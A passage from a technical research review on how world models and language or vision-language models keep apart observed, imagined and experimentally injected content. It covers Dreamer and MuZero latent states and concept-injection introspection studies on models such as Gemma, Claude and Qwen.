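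Here $h_t$ is a recurrent state that carries information forward from earlier steps, $a_{t-1}$ is the last action, and $x_t$ is the current image. The model draws the observed latent $z_t$ from a distribution $q$ that depends on $x_t$, and the predicted latent $\hat{z}_t$ from a distribution $p$ that does not. To imagine a future, the model feeds $\hat{z}_t$ into the next step in place of $z_t$ and continues from there.

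The division is imperfect because both latents depend on $h_t$. An observed latent therefore reflects the model's prediction as well as its input, and the first imagined states still carry much information from earlier images.

### A training term that draws the two together

Training penalizes the difference between $q$ and $p$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \ln \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

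Suppose a latent has two values, "ball" and "no ball". After seeing the image, the model gives "ball" a probability of 0.9. Without the image, it had predicted 0.6. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.365 - 0.139 \approx 0.23 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits. The divergence would be zero if the model had predicted 0.9, and 1.76 nats if it had predicted 0.1.

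DreamerV3 uses this divergence in two penalties. One changes the prediction to match the observed latent. The other, with a tenth of the weight, changes the observed latent to make it easier to predict. Training therefore pushes observed and imagined states to look alike, so any similarity between them is partly a result of the training objective.

The similarity also helps Dreamer's actor, the network that chooses actions, because the actor learns from imagined sequences of 16 steps and later acts on observed states. If the two kinds of state were very different, what it learned in imagination would be of little use.

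But the penalties do not make the states identical. Hafner and colleagues switch both off when the total divergence falls below 1 nat, so that the model does not discard useful detail from the image just to make its latents predictable. Four independent latents like the one in the example would have a total divergence of 0.91 nats, so neither penalty would apply. A classifier could still tell the two sources apart fairly well by calling a state "observed" only when all four latents come out as "ball". It would be right for 66% of observed states and 87% of predicted ones, an average of 76%.

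### Decoding both kinds of state into images

The simplest way to compare observed and predicted states is to turn them back into images. Dreamer does this with a decoder trained along with the rest of the model. Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images of a maze or a walking robot, then had it predict the next 45 frames from the actions alone. The decoded frames show what the model predicts, but training the decoder also made the states easier to decode.

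*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) avoids this by training a decoder only after the world model is trained and frozen. The model received three frames of a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block, then imagined five more. In both the observed and imagined frames, the decoded block was in the right place but its rotation was blurry. Irrelevant objects almost disappeared from the imagined frames. Blurry rotation therefore doesn't distinguish imagined frames from observed ones, but missing objects might.

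On a second task, in which a robot lifts an object, the decoder sometimes drew an irrelevant block in the wrong place. The paper attributes this to the decoder rather than the world model. A decoder has its own weights and can add objects that the state does not contain, so its pictures alone are weak evidence about what the model has imagined.

### Probing both for the same variable

Probes give numbers that investigators can compare. In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) tested several world models in NoisyShape, an environment where a colored shape appears against a random video frame. Two actions move the color forward or backward through a cycle of four colors. Two others make the shape grow or shrink, and a shape that grows past its largest size turns into the next shape. The shape's position changes at random at every step.

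The team probed the model's states just after it had seen an image and again after it had imagined 15 steps of random actions. They calculated the correct answer for the second test from the starting point and the actions. To pass that test, a model has to update the color or shape correctly, not just remember it.

| Attribute (chance) | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | StarWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color (25%) | 99.9% → 99.7% | 99.4% → 71.4% | 100% → 100% |
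| Shape (25%) | 69.4% → 29.0% | 37.9% → 25.4% | 99.9% → 99.6% |
| Size (33%) | 98.9% → 87.5% | 74.5% → 33.3% | 100% → 100% |

DreamerV3's observed and imagined states look equivalent when probed only for color, but imagination seems to destroy the content when they are probed only for shape. The model's figure for imagined size is uncertain because it varied widely among three training runs (standard deviation 14 points).

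Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of shape to Dreamer's training on reconstruction, which rewards the model for reproducing backgrounds that fill most of the image. Their own system, StarWM, handles the background in a separate component that is not used in imagination. The explanation is plausible, but a low probe score could also mean that the shape information had changed format. The paper's description leaves unclear whether the team trained new probes on imagined states or reused those trained on observed states. If they reused them, this was a cross-decoding test, and failure would not show that the information was gone.

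DreamerV3's observed states also encode the shape's position almost exactly, with a mean squared error of 0.006 against 0.071 for a constant guess. No model could predict this position, because the environment samples a new one each time, so observed states contain a detail that imagined states cannot reliably reproduce. StarWM discards nearly all of this information, with an error of 0.066. Keeping only predictable information may make a model's imagined states more reliable, but it also removes details that could have distinguished observed states from imagined ones.

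Probing errors need a baseline, especially for quantities such as position that have no obvious chance level. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control with shuffled targets. A score of 100% means the probe did no better than the control.

### Error over longer imagined sequences

The training term in Dreamer compares only one-step predictions with observed states, and each prediction is made from a recurrent state that has had access to every earlier image. The term does not directly require the fifteenth imagined state to resemble the fifteenth observed one. Small errors can accumulate in an imagined sequence because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next.

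*DREAMSTEER* (2026) measured the distance between predicted and actual latents in a model that predicts the results of a robot's possible actions. The distance grew gradually with sequence length, but the predicted sequences were still good enough to rank the actions, which is all the system needs them for.

However, a prediction can differ from the recorded future without the model being at fault. In NoisyShape, even a perfect model would usually imagine the wrong position. A fairer baseline is the distance between two real sequences that start from the same state and use the same actions. If imagined sequences differ from real ones no more than real ones differ from each other, the model has captured everything that can be predicted.

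### Training a classifier on the source

The most direct measurement is a classifier that learns to label states as observed or predicted, but it seems to be missing from the literature on these systems. In Dreamer, it would be easy to set up. From the same $h_t$, an investigator can draw one latent from $q$ and one from $p$, which keeps the history, the actions and the time step equal. If there are as many observed latents as predicted ones, the divergence also limits how well any classifier can do with $h_t$ and one sampled latent:

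$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{D(q \,\|\, p)}{2}}$$

For a divergence of 1 nat, the limit is 85%. The classifier should receive sampled latents rather than the probabilities behind them. The rest of the model uses the samples, and the probabilities could reveal the source just because $p$ is less certain than $q$.

For longer sequences, the comparison should use observed and imagined states at the same time step after the same actions. Even then, the classifier might distinguish imagined states only by their vagueness. Adding observed states from blurred or partly covered images would test for this. If the classifier labels those states as imagined, it is responding to the uncertainty that often accompanies prediction rather than to prediction itself.

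### MuZero's planned states

Dreamer builds in similarity, so a system without such a term makes a useful comparison. MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced, plans by searching through imagined moves:

$$s^0 = \text{encoder}(o_1, \ldots, o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The encoder turns the observations so far into a state $s^0$. The dynamics network $g$ then predicts the state and reward after each imagined move $a^k$. From any of these states, the network $f$ estimates which moves are promising ($p^k$) and how well the game will go (the value, $v^k$).

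Standard training scores only the rewards, values and move choices. As *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) points out, the model does not have to reconstruct observations. No loss term compares a predicted state with the encoded state for the same position, either. The two kinds of state still have something in common, because $f$ has to produce correct outputs from both.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder together with MuZero to see what its planned states contain, using two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and three Atari games. In the board games, decoded positions stayed accurate for a few imagined moves and became blurry by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or vanished sooner. Sequences of decoded Atari frames stayed close to the real ones when the model predicted five steps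 ahead, the furthest it had predicted in training, but not when it predicted from the start of the game.

These pictures do not show what an ordinary MuZero represents. The decoder's training signal also changed the encoder and the dynamics network, and therefore the states they produced up to five steps ahead. For the Atari games, the team added another term that aligned predicted states with encoded ones, so the similarity there was again partly a result of the training objective. The additions had no consistent effect on playing strength, but the states can change even when playing strength does not. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that a reconstruction term left MuZero's performance roughly unchanged while making its model more faithful to the environment. A decoder trained on a frozen MuZero would be a better test of the original system.

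Two of Guei and colleagues' observations show that a blurry decoded picture can come from an observed state as well as a predicted one. States encoded directly from unfamiliar positions, which came from games early in training, decoded badly. In Breakout, the ball was missing from the decoded picture even when the model had just received the frame.

A predicted state can also be useful even if it does not depict a possible situation. MuZero's search sometimes continues past the end of a game because the network does not have the rules that would stop it. In one Gomoku example, Black had already won when an imagined White move completed a second row of five. The decoded board was blurry, but the value estimate still favored Black. Across 500 games, value estimates remained accurate for about ten steps beyond the end.

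### How planning copes with unreliable predictions

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examined ordinary MuZero agents without a decoder in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned. Errors were close to zero for short sequences but grew with length, and they were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

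Predicted states at the same depth therefore vary in accuracy with how familiar the actions are. MuZero benefits because its search favors moves to which its policy network assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those moves. When He and colleagues removed that guidance and used random play to evaluate positions, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

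Guei and colleagues identify another safeguard. The search averages values over many states, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If one state is overvalued by 0.3 and the next undervalued by 0.2, the average is off by only 0.05. Averaging reduced the error in this way in Go, but it didn't stop performance in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man from falling once the search ran to thousands of simulations per move.

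Neither safeguard requires a state to be marked as encoded or predicted. The search program records each state's source by keeping a tree with the encoded state at its root and predicted states below it, but the network $f$ receives only the state itself.

### Objects that disappear from view

Researchers can hide an object to test whether a network keeps representing it after it disappears from the input, much as people in the EEG experiment tracked an imagined disc. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies V-JEPA 2, a video model whose encoder represents the visible parts of a clip and whose predictor fills in representations of the missing parts.

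They made pairs of clips in which a ball either continued along its path or vanished, with no other difference. They then removed the ball's path from the encoder's input, starting at the moment when the clips diverged. The predictor filled in the gap, and they checked whether its prediction $\hat{z}$ was closer to the encoder's representation of the clip with the ball or the clip without it:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}$$

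A positive $e$ means that the prediction is closer to the clip with the ball. With the ViT-H version of the model, $e$ was positive in 92% of scenes just after a moving ball disappeared, but in no scenes 0.27 seconds later. Results were better for a stationary ball, with a positive $e$ in 41% of scenes on average, but copying the last visible view would have scored 97–98%.

The sharp drop exaggerates the loss. Average $e$ fell only from 0.014 to −0.030, while in scenes that never contained a ball it was −0.094. The prediction still carried a trace of the ball, but it was too weak to change the outcome of the comparison. The result also depends on how much of the remaining scene is visible. When Xie and Alanwar hid 90% of it, as in the model's original training, ViT-H kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. When most of the scene is visible, the predictor seems to fill gaps from their immediate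 surroundings instead of from earlier frames.

The team then had a box close over the ball and carry it away. From the encoder's representation of the closed box, a probe classified whether the ball was inside with 91–100% accuracy for 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes the whole clip at once and can draw on the earlier frames that show the ball, so this is not a memory in the strict sense. In matching clips where the box opened, the predictor had to fill in the interior. The encoder's probe found the ball in only 2% of those predictions after half a second and in none later.

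A new probe trained on the predictor's own output, however, distinguished scenes with the ball in the box from control scenes with 99–100% accuracy in ViT-H. The output therefore contained information about what had happened, but not in the form the encoder uses to represent a ball at that place. An investigator using only the encoder's probe would have concluded that the predictor had lost all trace of the ball. Using only the new probe could also have been misleading, because it may have detected some other difference between the scenes rather than a representation of a ball in the box.

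In another experiment, the result depended on the control. Xie and Alanwar tested whether Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a model that predicts video one token at a time, retained information about a ball inside a moving box. Tokens showing the ball had an advantage of 20.1 nats when the control was a box that had never held one, but the advantage disappeared (−2.7 nats) when the control was a ball that left the frame just as the box closed. The model predicted a ball somewhere in the scene, not specifically in the box. When the box stayed still, the advantage over the same control was 20.7 nats, so the model seemed to connect the ball with the box in that case.

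Further training can supply what V-JEPA 2 lacks. After the predictor was trained for 3,000 more steps on artificial scenes with boxes, its prediction was closer to the clip with the ball every time. This perfect score is less impressive because the test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes. The predictor also learned a fixed expectation that a moving ball would be in the gap, and often still indicated one there when the end of the clip showed an empty path. This resembles an object hallucination, because content from the weights overrides evidence in the input.

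### Networks without a built-in division

A language model has no loss term that compares a recalled dog with a seen one, so finding similar representations of the two is more informative than it would be in Dreamer. The similarity is still not a complete surprise, because the model, like MuZero, must use the same later layers to produce answers from both kinds of state. This alone favors putting the useful content in a common format.

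A world model can use observed and predicted states appropriately without labeling them, because the surrounding program tracks which is which. A vision-language model has no such program, but its later positions can still attend to the image tokens. It might therefore distinguish a seen dog from a recalled one by checking the image again when asked, without having stored a source label with its representation of the dog. A probe for source at the final position would then fail until a question prompted the check.

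Before drawing conclusions from a source probe that fails on a language model, an investigator could try the same procedure on Dreamer, where the correct labels are known and the divergence limits the achievable accuracy. The failure in the language model deserves more weight if the procedure comes close to that limit in Dreamer. If it misses a known difference there, the probe may be at fault.

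## Injecting a concept and asking the model for its source

In Dreamer, an investigator knows whether a state was observed or predicted because the software determines which it is. Concept injection gives similar knowledge about a language model. The investigator adds a concept direction, such as "dog", to the model's activations and asks the model about it. Because they know which concept they added and where, they can check whether the model identifies the concept and its source correctly.

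### Choosing a layer, a strength and a position

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues inject a concept $c$ at layer $L$ and position $t$ with the update

$$h_t^{(L)} \leftarrow h_t^{(L)} + \alpha\,\lVert h_t^{(L)} \rVert\,\hat{v}_c^{(L)}$$

Here $\hat{v}_c^{(L)}$ is the concept direction, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length. At layer 37 of Gemma-3-27B, an activation at the start of the answer has length about 51,600, so $\alpha = 0.2$ adds a vector of length about 10,300.

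Some other studies multiply the unscaled concept vector by a fixed number, which makes layers hard to compare. In Gemma, multiplying by 4 would add a vector 7% as long as the activation at layer 21, but 45% as long at layer 41.

The range of layers and injection strengths that work can be narrow. When the team injected concepts while Gemma wrote its answer, the model correctly reported none of them at layer 21, 16% at layer 29 and 38% at layer 37. At a strength of $\alpha = 0.1$ it usually missed the injection, and at 0.4 or more the injection could disrupt the format of its answer. To avoid inflating the result, the team chose the layer and strength using 50 concepts and then tested 100 others, of which the model correctly reported 33%.

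Where the concept is injected determines which part of the input it could be confused with. An injection at the image tokens changes what later positions can read from the picture. An injection at the answer positions (the few tokens that open the model's turn and every token it then writes) acts only while the model produces its report.

### Injected thoughts in Claude

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model first said that it detected a thought and only then named the concept. If the name could come first, a model could infer the injection from its own text, for example from its repeated mentions of aquariums.

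Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. This figure is approximate because it comes from 50 concepts at the best-performing setting. The released Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

Several controls rule out simple explanations. The same injections did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Random directions had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 of 100. A model might also claim a detection just to mention the concept, so Lindsey tried a prompt that invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The detection rate hardly changed, at 18%.

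In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and then described the ocean as calm. In another, after a very strong injection of "dust", it mentioned a faint speck of dust as though one were present.

To test whether models confuse injected thoughts with text, Lindsey injected a concept such as "bread" over the tokens of an unrelated sentence. He then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

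The model could do this without a marker for source. An injection two thirds of the way through the network leaves every earlier layer unchanged, so attention in those layers can still copy the sentence. Lindsey proposes a similar explanation, in which the model uses different attention heads for the two questions. Location alone could then keep the thought separate from the text. The model also never had to tell one from the other, because each question specified which to report. Asking whether the word "bread" had appeared in the sentence would have been a more direct test.

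Lindsey's pre-fill test checks whether a model regards a word in its reply as its own. He asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but pre-filled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually called it an accident. If he injected the concept "bread" over the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting a concept that didn't match the pre-filled word, or injecting the matching concept after that word, did not have this effect.

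The judgment therefore depends on earlier activations as well as on the transcript. This resembles Johnson and Raye's account of human memory, in which people infer a memory's source partly from traces of the mental operations that produced it. The injection could plant a trace of a false intention, or it could change what the model associates with the sentence, so that "bread" seems a natural response. The model could still repeat the sentence word for word, but its associations may have changed anyway.

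A visual version of this test did not work in Gemma. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked for the main object in a picture and pre-filled the wrong answer. Even when they injected the concept of the wrong object beforehand, the model accepted the answer as intentional in at most 1.3% of trials. The picture may explain the difference from the text version, because it shows which object is correct, while a request for whatever word comes to mind has no correct answer.

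### Reporting what is seen and what is injected

The same team's main experiment asks about both sources at once. Gemma receives an image and a prompt that explains the injections and states, "An injected thought is separate from the image you are shown." It then fills in three fields:

- SEEN takes the name of the most prominent visible object, if there is one.
- INJECTED takes "yes" if the model detects an added thought and "no" if it doesn't.
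- THOUGHT takes the name of that thought's concept, if the model detected one.

In the basic test, the image is plain gray. The team counts a trial as a clean identification only if the model reports an injection, names the right concept under THOUGHT and does not name it under SEEN. Gemma did this in 34.7% of trials. The language-similarity program that scored the answers accepted rather loose matches, but the rate was still 31.3% when only the exact word counted.

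| Control | What it rules out | Result in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | A habit of reporting injections | 3 reports in 972 trials |
| Random direction of the same strength | A response to any disturbance of that size | No reports in 150 trials |
| Scoring each answer against an unrelated concept | Lucky matches | 0% |
| Unrelated questions with the answer "no" | A general tendency to say yes | No answers changed to "yes" |
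| The same injection, with a request for the first word that comes to mind | Naming through ordinary steering | Exact word in 3.3% of trials |

Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its output, can make the model name a concept without detecting anything. The low score in the last row is therefore the most important, but it doesn't settle whether the model detects the injected concept, because the two prompts make different words likely. Steering may have more influence when the model is asked for an injected concept than when it is asked for any word.

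The other five models did not pass this test. The table gives results with the gray image, except in the last column, which uses an image of an unrelated object.

| Model | Reports a concept injection | Reports a random direction | Exact name | Exact name from steering alone | Concept reported as seen | Clean identification with another object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 0% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 22.7% | 2.7% |
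| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | Not available | 48.7% | 16.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B reported more injections than Gemma but hardly ever named the concept. LLaVA reported random directions nearly as often as concepts, so its reports were mostly not specific to concepts. It also did not follow the steering prompt, so it has no baseline.

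### How thoughts become sights

Gemma's errors are more relevant to the question of source than its successes. With the gray image, it put the injected concept under SEEN in 22.7% of trials, describing an injected thought as a visible object. These errors and the clean identifications together made up 57% of trials, and the errors were about two fifths of that combined total.

This error rose from 0% to 51% as injection strength increased, as we would expect if the model used strength to judge whether content is real. But SEEN was also the first field in the answer, so a strong injection may have pushed the concept into the first available space. When the team moved SEEN to the end, Gemma still reported the concept as seen in 17.3% of trials at $\alpha = 0.2$, so order does not explain the whole error at that strength. Repeating the full range of strengths with SEEN last would show whether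 the rise depends on order.

When the model mentioned a concept injected into the visual pathway, it almost always made the error of reporting it as seen. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built the directions for these injections from the image tokens of pictures, because directions built from text had no concept-specific effect there. When they added a picture direction to the image tokens at layer 21, the model reported the concept as seen in 47–49% of trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. At layer 5, the concept appeared under SEEN in 62% of trials. Injections inside the image encoder had similar effects, and the model never reported an injection.

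Injecting random directions at the image tokens instead led the model to report an injection in up to 46% of trials, with no matching object, although that figure comes from a stronger injection. The model can therefore report that something is wrong at the image positions, but it tends not to when the change resembles an object.

These results fit the hypothesis that the network marks source by location. But the image injections differed from the answer injections in layer, strength and type of direction as well as in position. Comparing picture and text directions at the answer positions partly separates these factors. At layer 29, picture directions led to clean identifications about as often as text directions (6.7% and 5.3%), so a picture direction does not always produce a report of seeing. At layer 37, however, the rates were 4.7% for picture directions and 34.7% for text directions,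 so the type of direction matters too.

### Interference from a real picture

When a picture of another object replaced the gray image, Gemma usually named that object correctly, but clean identification of the injected concept fell from 34.7% to 2.7%, and detection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. The same happened with photographs from COCO, where clean identification fell from 41.7% to 1.9%.

The loss was smaller for injections at layer 33, where detection stayed at about 45%. In 9% of trials the model correctly reported both sources, for example a laptop it saw and an airplane it "thought". So the network can sometimes tell seen content from injected content, but not at the setting that worked best with a gray image.

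The image-token replacement described at the start places this interference between layers 15 and 25. Switching to the gray image's tokens from layer 5 or 15 onward restored clean identification to about 33%, but switching from layer 25 or later left it below 3%. The team did not test the layers in between.

After the later replacements, the model reported the injected concept as seen in 69–77% of trials, even though the picture was now gray. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that the text positions had already registered that something was in view, and the injected concept determined what the model reported it to be. If so, the network represents the presence of an object separately from its identity, much like the separate source component in the simplified model of an activation. The team did not look for a representation of presence, but an investigator could train a probe for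 it at layer 25 and test the probe on objects that were not in its training data.

### The effect of the prompt

Small changes to the prompt also changed the reported source. The table shows injections at layer 37 with the gray image.

| Prompt | Reports an injection | Clean identification | Concept reported as seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 44.7% | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| Adds that most trials have no injection | 26.0% | 20.7% | 24.7% |
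| Paraphrase of the explanation | 80.0% | 18.0% | 52.7% |
| INJECTED comes first | 0% | 0% | 17.3% |
| Lindsey's introduction, adapted for images | 0% | 0% | 52.0% |

Removing only the sentence that distinguishes thoughts from images lowered clean identification to 10% and raised reports of seeing the concept to 65%. The model therefore succeeded partly because it was told how to sort the content.

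The paraphrased prompt also caused the reverse error. With no injection, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects. It typically named an association with the object, such as "temptation" for an apple or "loyalty" for a dog. The model attributed to the experimenter an association that its own weights had produced in response to the picture.

A model can have information about an injected concept without reporting it. The team estimated a direction at layer 45 that separates states leading to "yes" from states leading to "no" in the INJECTED field. When the INJECTED field came first, adding this direction raised clean identification from 0% to 38.7%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. With Lindsey's introduction, the same direction raised "yes" answers to 39%, but clean identification reached only 2.7% and the concept still appeared under SEEN in about half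 the trials. Under the main prompt, adding the direction produced false alarms on 83% of images without an injection.

### From injected concepts to captions

An injected concept can also enter an ordinary description. The team took 108 COCO photographs, chose an object absent from each, and asked Gemma for a one-sentence caption, using a prompt that didn't mention thoughts. None of the captions named the absent object before the injection, but 87% did after the team added the object's picture direction to the image tokens at layer 21. The effect was specific to the injected concept, since injecting a different one never produced the chosen object.

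When the team asked whether the absent object was in the photograph, the injection had much less effect. The share of "yes" answers rose from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and injecting random directions raised it about as much. A benchmark of yes/no questions would therefore miss most of these hallucinations.

The gap between captions and direct questions also shows that a caption can report an injected object as seen even when the network has information that distinguishes it from a real one. When asked directly, Gemma said yes for 96% of objects that were in the photographs. If injected objects had left the network in the same state as real ones, it should have said yes to them at a similar rate.

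The experiment shows one way an object hallucination could arise, but not that hallucinations normally arise this way. An experimenter adds the injected direction all at once, at full strength and at chosen positions. When the model's weights supply a kettle for a kitchen scene, the kettle's representation builds up over several layers, along with related activity. It might be harder to detect than an injected one because it fits its surroundings, or easier to classify because the network computed it in the usual way. These experiments don't show which is the case. Only Gemma named concepts more often than steering alone explains, so even the result for injected content may not apply to vision-language models in general.

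### Circuits that detect an injection

How a model detects an injection affects what its report means. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced how Gemma-3-27B detects injections, using text-only prompts. They too found that layer 37 worked best.

They used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate the MLPs with features that are easier to interpret. The features suggest a process with two stages:

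1. Just after the injection, many features become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each responds to some directions and not others. The team calls them evidence carriers.
2. The evidence carriers suppress later "gate" features, which promote the answer "no" by default. With the gates suppressed, the model can say yes.

To test the gates, the team injected a concept into the model but reset the gate features to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Giving the gates their injected values in a run without an injection produced false detections in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore have a large effect on detection but do not fully account for it.

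The strongest gate is in layer 45, the same layer where adding a "yes" direction restored missing reports in the visual experiment. It is most active when nothing is injected, and becomes less active when the experimenter either adds or subtracts a concept vector. This fits a mechanism that responds to departures from normal activity rather than to particular concepts.

The team also tested whether the model detects some concepts only because their vectors happen to point in a direction that makes it answer "yes". If detection depended on a single direction, then for two concepts $A$ and $B$, at most one of $A - B$ and $B - A$ could trigger it. Both triggered it in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

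Detection also depends on how developers train a model after it learns to predict text. Before this later training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to detect injections appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Reported detection rates thus reflect a model's tendency to answer yes as well as what its activations contain.

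Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a different kind of circuit using a task that needs no judge. Each prompt contains ten labeled tokens, and the experimenter injects a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label of the affected token or "none", and only the first token of its answer counts. Averaged over six sets of labels, three models identified the right token in 44% to 66% of trials, against a chance level of about 10%. These figures are for concepts the team had selected because the models located them well.

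The team used activation patching to find 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers of each model that affect whether it reports any position. One or two later "router heads" help select which position. In one test, the team patched in gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one token and router-head outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model named the router heads' token in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' token in 3–5%.

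Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that no single attention head mattered much in Gemma. The difference between the tasks may explain this. In Zou and colleagues' task, the change is at an earlier token, so attention has to carry information about it to the answer. In Lindsey's set-up, the injection continues at the positions where the model writes its answer, so the MLPs there can respond to it directly.

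The ten-token task also shows that a network can track where an unusual state occurred. This ability is part of judging a source by location, but it is not sufficient, because a model can do the task without distinguishing states caused by an injection from states caused by the text.

### Detection without a report, and without the right content

A model can deny that a concept was injected even when its activations show signs of the injection. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), as described by Macar and colleagues, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into a Qwen model only during the first part of a conversation and asked about it later. The model usually denied the injection, but the logit lens showed a signal of it in intermediate layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection could work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%.

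Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar signal in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the models answered "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, then fell in later layers. Injections lowered the ratio for ordinary questions with the answer "no", so a general push toward "yes" does not explain the increase.

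Their main claim is that models detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. They injected 821 concepts at many layers. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of the injections, but it named at most 13.9% correctly at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, though they should have been related if the detection mechanism conveyed even part of the content.

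In another test, Lederman and Mahowald placed the injected word in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. At every layer, this improved naming more than detection. Better naming is not surprising, since the added word gives the model an obvious guess, but the small effect on detection suggests that naming and detection are at least partly separate processes. Naming dropped sharply when the injection stopped before the model began its answer, so steering during the answer seems to supply much of the correct content.

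Gemma named the exact concept in 70% of the trials where it reported an injection. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim, because the injection was still active when the model filled in THOUGHT. An investigator could test whether the model relied on the active injection by switching it off after the model writes "INJECTED: yes". If the model still named the concept, it would have to be using something it had stored.

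Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that detection rates can easily be misleading. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one setting where it reported injections in itself clearly more often, injections still led it to report, in 29% of trials, that it felt as though it had hands.

### Injection or anything unusual

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two requirements for introspection. The model's report must depend on internal states that cannot be inferred from the input, and the model must represent something *about* those states, such as "this thought was put here". A simple detector that flags overly large activations would meet the first requirement but not the second.

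Singh and colleagues' objection that cues in the input may be enough concerns a different kind of experiment, in which models learn to predict labels that researchers derive from the models' own activations. One such experiment asked models to predict how strongly their activations favored a fact from memory, such as Paris being the capital of France, or a false claim from the prompt, such as Rome being the capital. Gemma-3-27B predicted these labels with 48% and 42% accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and reached 57% and 50%. The model could have made its predictions from the same embeddings without using any later activations, so its accuracy was not evidence that it could detect which source its activations favored.

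Singh and colleagues accept that cues in the input cannot explain the detection of injected concepts, but they argue that the usual design cannot separate two explanations. Each trial contains either an injection or nothing unusual, so a model could answer correctly by detecting that something is unusual, without detecting that its activations were altered. The researchers added trials in which the prompt pushed the model strongly toward a concept. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the prompt's influence from an injection.

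The models attributed to an intervention something that came from the text, which is a failure of source monitoring. This may happen because any input that produces unusual activity could suppress the gate features. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can still count as introspection if the cause is internal and the report depends on it. Either way, a signal for unusual activity would not distinguish a recalled dog from a seen one, because recalling a dog in a suitable context is not unusual.

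Gemma's low false-alarm rate under the main prompt does not answer the objection, because an anomaly detector would also rarely respond to ordinary pictures and plain patterns. A visual version of the missing control would show Gemma strange but genuine pictures, such as a zebra in a bathtub. If Gemma reported injected thoughts for these, its detections would be responses to surprise. If it reported seeing the zebra and reported nothing as injected, the signal would be more specific to interventions.

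### Source judgments without an injection

Injection adds content that no ordinary run would contain, so it helps to compare these results with tests that leave the activations alone, such as Ranjan and colleagues' test of whether models can identify which words they generated. The models scored perfectly on immediate questions, but this does not require any memory of having generated the words. The words were still in the context, so a model could determine from it whether the prompt had supplied the second word or instructed the model to generate it.

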